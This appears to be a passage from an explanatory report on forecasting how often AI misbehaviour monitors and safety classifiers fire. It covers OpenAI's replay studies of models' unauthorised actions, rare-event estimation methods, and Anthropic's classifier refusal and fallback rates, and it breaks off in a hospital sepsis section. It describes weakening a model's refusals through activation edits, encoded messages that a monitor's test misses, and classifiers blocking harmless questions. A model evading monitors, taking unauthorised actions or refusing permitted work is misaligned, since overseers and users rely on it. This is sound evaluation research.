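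### Changes while the same model is in use

Misbehaviour rates also change while the same model is in service. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the models before GPT-5.4 and found that the median category's rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, rates varied more between models, so the very large changes came with new models.

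Some of this weekly variation must be chance. GPT-5.2's sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce only about three alerts a week. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) during these periods, which could have changed the model's behaviour.

If the drift is real, an older sample makes a worse forecast. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study end on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the researchers began measuring GPT-5.4. They had chosen a long window to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. Using recent traffic would reduce only the error caused by changes in conversations, which was usually the smaller source of error in the worst forecasts. Recent traffic also can't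 include requests that people will make only because the new model has new abilities.

### Imitating the tools

The environment is hardest to copy for agents that edit files and run commands. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of other systems at the time. An evaluator can't simply connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the model might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

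The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this by having GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of about 120,000 Codex tasks that OpenAI employees had originally done with GPT-5.4. The simulator had access to the original run, so it could return the same result when GPT-5.5 made the same call. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time and look up past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services.

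Realism was measured by asking a GPT-5.4-based judge to pick the real continuation of a task when shown a real and a simulated one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that the graders fire at the right rate. The judge compares typical runs, while OpenAI put serious misbehaviour at only 0.01% of these simulated runs, which would be about 12 in 120,000. A simulator could be convincing in almost all situations and still be unrealistic in the few that tempt a model to misbehave. The result also depends on the judge and the models involved. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged simulations of itself, it picked the simulated run 42% of the time.

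More direct evidence comes from having GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks, which produced misalignment rates close to those in the real runs, just about within the error bars. For GPT-5.6 Sol, simulation predicted more serious unauthorised actions than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when employees started using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results compare models on employees' coding tasks, so an operator can't infer from them how often a monitor will fire on customers' tasks.

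### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a set of published conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in exchange for allowing their chats to be published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations.

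Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. (Large errors raise the 1.75× mean above the median of 1.5×.) The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, only slightly better than chance. An auditor could use them to learn roughly which problems are common, but the error is too large for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

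Auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of WildChat's disadvantage may come from the smaller sample, since a category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would produce only about five alerts. The rest presumably comes from differences between WildChat's users and today's. Reweighting the conversations could correct for some of these differences, but Williams and colleagues did not try it.

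To reweight WildChat, an auditor would need to know what current traffic looks like. OpenAI could provide this without releasing any conversations, for example by publishing the shares of traffic by topic, language and length. The auditor could then weight each group of WildChat conversations by its share of current traffic. This method requires WildChat to include every kind of current traffic, and it probably doesn't, because some requests depend on features that ChatGPT didn't have in 2024. Reweighting also wouldn't change the simulated environment, so even perfect weights probably wouldn't bring the error much below the 1.75× that the researchers got with OpenAI's own traffic.

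## Estimating events too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI's replay of about 200,000 old conversations could measure misbehaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies. If an event occurs once in a million replies, a sample of that size has an 82% chance of containing no cases.

An evaluator who sees no events can still put a limit on the rate. If an event has probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so zero events in n trials gives a 95% upper bound of

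p ≤ 3/n

If a test of one million conversations produces no events, the upper bound on the event rate is three in a million, which still allows 30 events in the next ten million conversations. Lowering that to one event would take a test of 30 million conversations with no events. The bound is weaker if the conversations are not independent. For example, if the million conversations came from 10,000 users, and each user either always or never causes the event, the test amounts to 10,000 trials and the bound allows 3,000 events in ten million conversations.

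Very low rates still matter on a large service. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. A monitor that fired on one in a million of them would produce about 2,500 alerts a day. An evaluator can estimate such a rate from thousands of items by making the event artificially common and reweighting the results to correct for that, or by extrapolating from items that came close to causing it.

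### Tilting a sample towards the event

Suppose each message has three parts, each part independently has a 1% chance of containing a suspicious term, and a monitor fires only if all three parts contain one. The monitor fires on 0.01³ of messages, or one in a million, so 1,000 random messages will almost certainly produce no alert.

The evaluator instead uses a tilted distribution, generating 1,000 messages in which each part contains a suspicious term half the time. The monitor fires on about one message in eight, or 125. Each of those 125 messages has an importance weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimated firing rate is therefore 125 × 0.000008/1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 8% of that. Random sampling would need about 143 million messages to be as precise.

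Now suppose the monitor also fires on messages written in a certain code, which make up four in a million, so the true firing rate is five in a million. The evaluator doesn't know about the code, so encoded messages are as rare in the tilted sample as in the traffic, and the sample has a 99.6% chance of containing none. The evaluator still reports one in a million with a standard error of 8%, although the true rate is nearly 50 standard errors higher.

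The estimate is still unbiased, but only because about one sample in 2,000 would include an encoded message with no suspicious terms, and the estimate from that sample would be roughly 1,500 times too high.

Tilting the sample improves on the 3/n bound only for causes of alerts that the tilt makes more common. A defensive mixture that draws a tenth of the sample from ordinary traffic would not solve this. If that tenth is 100 messages and none of them triggers an alert, the result only rules out firing rates above 3%.

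### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared tilted sampling with extrapolation on models small enough for the estimates to be checked by brute force. The models have one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The event is that the model outputs a particular token. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, or score, so only the input is random.

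The inputs come from eight artificial distributions in which each token is drawn independently:

- hexadecimal strings
- capitalised fragments of Python names
- Python code ending in a colon
- Python code starting with "if"
- "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish text fragments
- prompts that pair letters with words beginning with them

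For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) inputs, in which even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) estimates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more common:

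qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) e^(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, sᵢ(x) is the token's average effect on the logit at that position, and a lower T gives a stronger tilt. The method repeats the measurement on the tilted inputs and refines the tilt over 256 rounds. It treats positions separately, so it can't capture, for example, that the target is likely only when the last two tokens match.

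Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can capture such interactions because it weights each complete input by e^(M/T), where M is the target's logit. The resulting distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that eventually produces inputs in the right proportions.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a normal curve to the gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the gap would reach zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations from which the model computes its logits. It rescales these activation vectors, then splits each into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder that is uncorrelated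 with it. Combining every part with every remainder turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The estimate is reliable only if the parts and remainders are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

The table converts the average squared errors on a log scale into factors. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

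| Model | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 12.7 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Two layers | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Four layers | 14.0 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. Wu and Hilton think MHIS does better on larger models because interactions between tokens matter more in those models. MHIS's accuracy still varied widely. On the four-layer model, its typical error was a factor of 2.7 for the letter-and-word prompts and 9 for the Spanish prompts.

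These figures are too optimistic for practical use, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave such estimates for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them.

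Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into more likely steps and working with activations instead of inputs. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally harmful, their method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were treated as much more harmful, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The better choice for an operator therefore depends on whether unexpected alerts or idle reviewers would be worse.

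Despite its weaker results, extrapolation has an advantage when triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random makes the probability of that code easy to estimate.

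### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query it nearly always refuses may still have some probability p of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure p for 100 to 1,000 test queries, then forecast the highest p among tens of thousands of queries, which they call the worst-query risk.

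The relation they fit follows in four steps:

1. Give each query the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Assume that the share S of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially among the highest scores, so that log S = b − cψ.
3. For the score that one query in n exceeds, S = 1/n. Solving for that score gives ψₙ = (log n + b)/c.
4. Convert the score back to a probability: −log pₙ = A n^(−1/c), where A = e^(−b/c).

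The assumption in step 2 comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, including the Gumbel, which has an exponential tail. The theory doesn't establish that these scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues support that choice with an analogy to how a model's errors shrink during training, and with the quality of the resulting forecasts.

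Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, and the formula applies the same ratio to each further tenfold increase. It predicts that one query in 10,000 will have a p above 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a p above 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. If the second measurement had been 2 × 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 3.9%. Small errors matter because the researchers fit the line to only the ten highest scores.

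The researchers tested the method on generated queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, and they could calculate this probability without repeated sampling.

Extreme-value forecasts of the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

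Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold, which is much closer to estimating a firing rate. Their test sets contained almost no such queries. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the log-normal curve was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 complete answers to each query, sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5, compared with about 3 when using the highest p in the test set as the forecast. But many of these probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling, which leaves less room for large errors.

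The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they have no direct evidence that the straight line continues that far.

### Answers from a deliberately unsafe model

Measuring p by repeated sampling requires many answers when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by sampling from an unsafe version of the model. They can compute exact importance weights because both versions provide the probability of every token.

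The researchers make the unsafe version by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly removing it so that the model refuses less often. They blend the two models' token probabilities, and can switch back to the original model partway through an answer, to keep a few large weights from dominating the estimate. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

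The main test used 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, and another model judged the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Estimates from 1,000 answers by the unsafe versions generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

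The comparison excludes every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. According to the published figures, this removes 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The method therefore remains unchecked on the rarest events, where it would be most useful. For one request to Phi-4, it estimated a probability of five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

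The exclusion also distorts the comparison for some of the requests that remain. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If it does, the ordinary estimate is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate from the unsafe model looks too low by the same factor.

The unsafe version could also miss a cause, like the code in the earlier example. Weakening refusal makes the harmful answers it would have prevented more common, but it may not increase dangerous advice that a model gives because it misunderstood a question. Blending in the original model keeps such answers possible, but a sample of 1,000 may still contain none.

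*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to tilt answers. A program proposes edits to an answer and accepts or rejects each one, much as MHIS does with inputs. Angell and colleagues note that the paper's experiments measured readability, so they don't show how well the method would estimate safety failures.

Even knowing the exact probability that a query gets a harmful answer tells us little about other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11% of the original wordings, but for 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimated risk for each request.

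The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. They split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups. The result therefore provides little evidence about requests on new subjects.

### When the rare event is an alert

All these methods can estimate a monitor's firing rate if the event is defined as the monitor firing. Liu and colleagues already define their event as a score at or above a threshold. Their method uses the original model to generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem likely to reach the threshold and drop some of the others. It weights the answers to keep the estimate unbiased. An operator who changes the threshold, or even the monitor, can reuse the same answers, whereas an unsafe model tuned to the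 old monitor might rarely produce answers that the new one flags. The estimate could still be imprecise if the copied answers are unlike those that trigger the new monitor.

An operator can also estimate the rate by extrapolating from the monitor's scores. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method of Jones and colleagues to the tail of a model's risk scores. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 test messages score above 2, 0.1% score above 4, and the monitor fires on scores above 8. If the tail is exponential, the monitor will fire on one message in 100,000. But if one message in 20,000 belongs to a kind that always scores 9, the true rate is about six times as high, and the test has a 61% chance of containing no such message.

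To turn probabilities for single queries into a firing rate for the whole service, an operator has to average them over a random sample of queries. Generating more answers per query can't make up for queries missing from the sample. If the monitor fires half the time on one query in a million and never on the others, a sample of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of the queries that can trigger it.

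The studies also use fixed input distributions. Wu and Hilton know the probability of every input because they wrote the rules that generate them. The probability of a real user's message is unknown, so an evaluator who oversamples some kinds of messages can't compute the exact weights needed to correct for it. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Angell and colleagues use fixed sets of queries and leave estimates for ordinary users' prompts to future work.

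A change in traffic can also invalidate the 3/n bound. After a million conversations without an alert, an operator might plan for at most 30 alerts in the next ten million. If 0.01% of those conversations come from a new app that triggers the monitor in 10% of its conversations, that app alone will cause about 100 alerts.

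## Anthropic's safety classifiers in production, from 0.38% of conversations to Fable 5

Anthropic has published firing rates on real traffic for several generations of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The rates range from 0.036%, for an intermediate design, to about 44%, for an early prototype. Much of that range comes from differences in what Anthropic counted and what it wanted the classifiers to catch, so the rates are a poorer guide to accuracy than they seem.

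| System | Published figure | Unit | What the classifiers should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Improved version | about 1.74% refused | Claude.ai traffic | The same |
| Chemical version (2025) | 0.38 percentage points more refused | Conversations | Chemical weapons |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% refused | Queries | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
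| Claude Fable 5 at launch (2026) | under 5% rerouted | Sessions | Cyberattacks, most biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model |

All of these are the company's own, unaudited figures.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a prototype built to withstand attacks by paid outside testers. They set its thresholds for robustness, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its harmless training examples were synthetic or came from a pool of benign data that contained no production conversations.

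A random sample of 100 conversations would easily reveal an error of that size, since at a true rate of 44% it has almost no chance of showing fewer than 25 refusals. The rate also affects how to interpret the security test. No tester got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the system they attacked used thresholds too strict for any product.

The team then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, generated more varied training examples and reset the thresholds. Under the prototype's blocking rules, the improved version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, a 25-fold reduction. The better-known figure of 0.38 percentage points comes from a version that looks only for chemical weapons information, so the gap between it and 44% reflects both a better method and a narrower task.

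The researchers used public data to choose the chemical version's two thresholds, one for inputs and one for outputs. They picked the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages, refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single-message queries, and raise the refusal rate by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. These limits differ by a factor of ten, so predicting the production rate from them would require some idea of which dataset Claude.ai's traffic most resembled.

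### What 5,000 conversations can rule out

Sharma and colleagues measured the chemical version on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from users on the Free and Pro plans. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement of the system that the increase was not statistically significant.

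That doesn't make zero a plausible value for the true rise. The researchers' error bars treat each system's refusal rate as a separate proportion. If the two rates, p₁ and p₂, came from independent samples of n conversations each, the standard error of their difference would be

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

Suppose Claude refused 1.5% of conversations by itself and 1.88% with the classifiers. The standard error of the rise would be 0.26 points, and its 95% interval would run from −0.13 to 0.89 points. That interval excludes a rise of one point but is consistent with no rise.

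But the researchers seem to have run both systems on the same conversations, and a classifier that only blocks can't make Claude refuse less. If Claude's own answers were identical in both runs, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The 95% Wilson interval for 19 in 5,000 is 0.24% to 0.59%, well above zero. If Claude wrote new answers for each run, chance differences in its own refusals would make the result less certain. An operator planning for a million conversations should still expect a few thousand extra refusals.

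Measuring the rise with a relative error of 20% would have required a larger sample of around 26,000 conversations, based on Liu's rule that this precision takes about 100 positive cases. With independent samples and the assumed refusal rates, a team would need about 18,000 conversations per system for an 80% chance of finding a rise of 0.38 percentage points statistically significant.

Even then, the sample would be too small to estimate the block rate for particular kinds of user. If 1% of conversations concern chemistry, a sample of 5,000 contains about 50 of them, and the classifiers would probably block one or two. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested WildChat's chemistry conversations separately. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of these, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. With 1,000 conversations in the test, the 95% interval for the 3.4% is roughly 2.4% to 4.7%.

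The rate varied even more between exams. The classifiers fired on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. If 1% of Claude.ai traffic resembled the GPQA questions, that traffic alone would add 0.26 percentage points, about two-thirds of the measured rise. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

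Ordinary chemistry questions probably don't explain the rise on Claude.ai. At a rate of 3.4%, they would have to make up 11% of all conversations to account for the 0.38 points. Some of the remaining refusals may be unrelated to chemistry, because the researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to communicate with Claude in code, and a harmless word puzzle could plausibly trigger it.

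### An increase quoted as a refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues cite 0.38% as the earlier system's refusal rate on production traffic, but that was only the increase in refusals from adding the classifiers. The full rate, including Claude's own refusals, must have been higher (1.88% under the assumption above). The error matters less in their comparison with the new system's 0.05%, since that figure also leaves out Claude's own refusals.

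Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of conversations to 0.05% of queries. These rates have different units, and the two systems also had different rules and thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they rebuilt the older design and report production rates for it and three newer designs.

| System | Refused in production | Sent to a second stage | Model guarded in attack tests |
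|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | no second stage | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | no second stage | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | about 10% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Final system | 0.050% | about 5.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The final system refuses 32% less often than the rebuilt older design, not 87% less often. It refuses 39% more often than the two-stage cascade, so its advantages over the cascade are that it uses less compute and performs better against attackers.

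This comparison is also imperfect. According to the paper's appendix, the rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, so they probably cover different weeks and different models. According to the main text, however, the 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Sampling error should be tiny either way, since ten million queries would yield about 5,000 refusals, give or take 140. A bigger concern is that December may not be typical, since many students are on holiday and may ask fewer science questions.

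In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the false positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. It can't be much higher, because nearly all queries are harmless.

### Multiplying the rates of two stages

In the final system, a probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If its score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to block. The overall firing rate is

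overall rate = share escalated × share of escalated exchanges blocked

With 5.5% escalated and 0.05% blocked overall, the system blocks about 0.9% of the exchanges that the probe escalates.

An evaluator has to measure that 0.9% on escalated exchanges because the two stages don't fire independently. Both detect the same kind of content, so the classifier is much more likely to fire on exchanges that the probe escalates. Suppose a team runs the larger classifier on ordinary traffic, finds that it fires on 0.1%, and multiplies this by the 5.5% escalation rate to get 0.0055%. If the probe escalated everything that the classifier would flag, and the classifier alone made the final decision, the overall rate would be the full 0.1%, or 18 times the team's estimate.

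The two-stage cascade in the table shows how large this error can be. Cunningham and colleagues set its second stage to fire on 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and about 10% of traffic reached that stage. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, but the cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic. The exchange classifier, which had no first stage and was also set to fire on 0.1% of WildChat, refused almost the same share. The similar rates suggest that the first stage passed on most of what the second would have blocked, although the two systems used different underlying models.

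The final system's score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's, so the classifier's own rate on ordinary traffic is even less useful. If the system blocked at a score of 2, an exchange that the classifier scored 1 would pass with a probe score of 2 but be blocked with a probe score of 3.

The two shares also change when the mix of traffic changes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did. In a hypothetical example, science makes up 5% of traffic, the probe escalates 60% of it, and the system blocks 1.5% of those escalated exchanges. The probe escalates 2.6% of everything else, and the system blocks 0.2% of that. These rates reproduce the published escalation rate of 5.5% and block rate of 0.05%. If science doubles to 10% of traffic, the escalation rate rises to 8.3%.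 Assuming that the system still blocks 0.9% of escalated exchanges gives an overall block rate of 0.076%, but the true rate is 0.095% because the escalated exchanges now contain more science.

The escalation rate is worth forecasting separately because it determines how much compute the system uses. In the cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second. Running the first stage on everything and the second on 10% of traffic took about 43% as much compute as running the second on everything. A probe adds almost no compute, so the final system needs about 5.5% as much as that same baseline. This is about an eighth of what the cascade used, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the probe began escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, compute use would double, even if users saw no more refusals.

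### Fable 5 and the 5% of sessions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fires, an older model answers instead, and the product notifies the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, Anthropic estimated from early data that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average.

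The previous system's 0.05% rate does not apply to Fable 5, because it comes from classifiers that covered only weapons of mass destruction, guarded a different model and refused queries instead of rerouting them. The change of unit from queries to sessions can't easily explain the gap between the two numbers. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering a fallback, a session would need about 100 queries to reach a 5% chance.

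The classifiers fired on some harmless questions even though their average rate was low. When Anthropic later changed the biology classifier, it told users to expect far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms, so the launch version had evidently been rerouting some of these. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had expected the safeguards to frustrate legitimate users.

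Both can be true because an average under 5% places almost no limit on the rate in a small group. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and 90% of those involve a fallback, while the other 97% have a rate of 1.5%. The overall rate is then 4.2%, within Anthropic's figure, even though nine in ten biology sessions involve a fallback. Frequent users may also notice fallbacks when the rate is low, since ten independent sessions at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one.

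Tests by outsiders give much higher rates on some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must have intervened on at least 37.6% of the questions.

The same article provides enough information to estimate a rate for Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it handled itself, 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted responses to the older model, and 22.0% overall. If the overall score is a simple average over tasks, a diverted share d satisfies

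22.8(1 − d) + 17.6d = 22.0

which gives d = 15%. After allowing for rounding in the scores, the share could be anywhere from about 13% to 18%. Neither benchmark resembles ordinary use, so these rates don't contradict the company's average.

Anthropic also made the classifier broad on purpose. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Much of the rerouting was therefore intended, and the classifier is working as designed when it fires on a harmless question about photosynthesis.

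This makes "false positive" ambiguous. In its August account of the biology safeguards, Anthropic used the term for harmless biology questions that the launch version blocked. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, Anthropic defined it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Under the second definition, Anthropic could lower the number of false positives by widening what it intends the classifier to block, even if the classifier kept blocking the same uses. The firing rate doesn't depend on the definition, so it is safer to compare across versions.

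The boundary also depends on the model being guarded. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model had become more capable, and it says they are more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5, its less restricted model. A security team that switched from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 could see more alerts for the same requests.

### An 85% cut and the mix of products

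Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across the company's products. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained it. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model. The drop might therefore have been nearly total for a medical student but small for a virologist.

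Anthropic measured the 85% reduction in its own testing and has described it in two ways. The August post applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests had caused 60% of biology fallbacks and the rest had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by only 51%. Both descriptions can be right, with professional research still blocked, only if harmless everyday questions caused nearly all the biology fallbacks at launch.

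An 85% cut in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks by less than 85% when fallbacks from other causes stay the same. If biology causes a share b of a product's fallbacks, the total falls by a fraction 0.85b. The table shows two hypothetical products, assuming that each affected session has only one cause of fallback, either biology or cybersecurity.

| | Chat app | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
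| Sessions with a fallback before the update | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of these caused by biology | 80% | 10% |
| Total reduction | 68% | 8.5% |
| Sessions with a fallback after the update | 1.28% | 1.83% |

The same update to the same classifier lowers the company-wide rate by different amounts depending on each product's share of sessions. If the chat app has 80% of all sessions, the rate falls 61%, from 3.6% to 1.39%. If the coding tool has 80%, the rate falls only 28%, from 2.4% to 1.72%.

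Before the update, customers moving from the chat app to the coding tool would have lowered the company-wide fallback rate, because the coding tool had fewer fallbacks. After the update, the same move raises the rate. An operator who tracks only the overall rate could mistake the effect of such a move for a change in the classifier or in users' behaviour, so it is better to forecast each product separately and then combine the results.

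In September, Anthropic estimated that its updated cybersecurity safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. A cut of that size would lower the imaginary coding tool's rate from 1.83% to 0.75%, a much larger improvement than the biology update achieved there. Some of the estimated reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

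The same firing rate can also affect customers differently depending on how they use the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes a later version, most Claude applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request presumably gets no answer, so a rate that is a minor nuisance in the chat app could break a developer's product.

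## Hospital sepsis alerts in the pandemic and tests for changed traffic

Anthropic's fallback rates fell because the company changed its classifiers, whereas American hospitals in the spring of 2020 were using the same sepsis model on a changed group of patients. The model, from the patient-records software company Epic Systems, scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many.

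In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts to see whether they had increased. They collected scores from four health systems between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020 and lined up the weeks by the hospitals' first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
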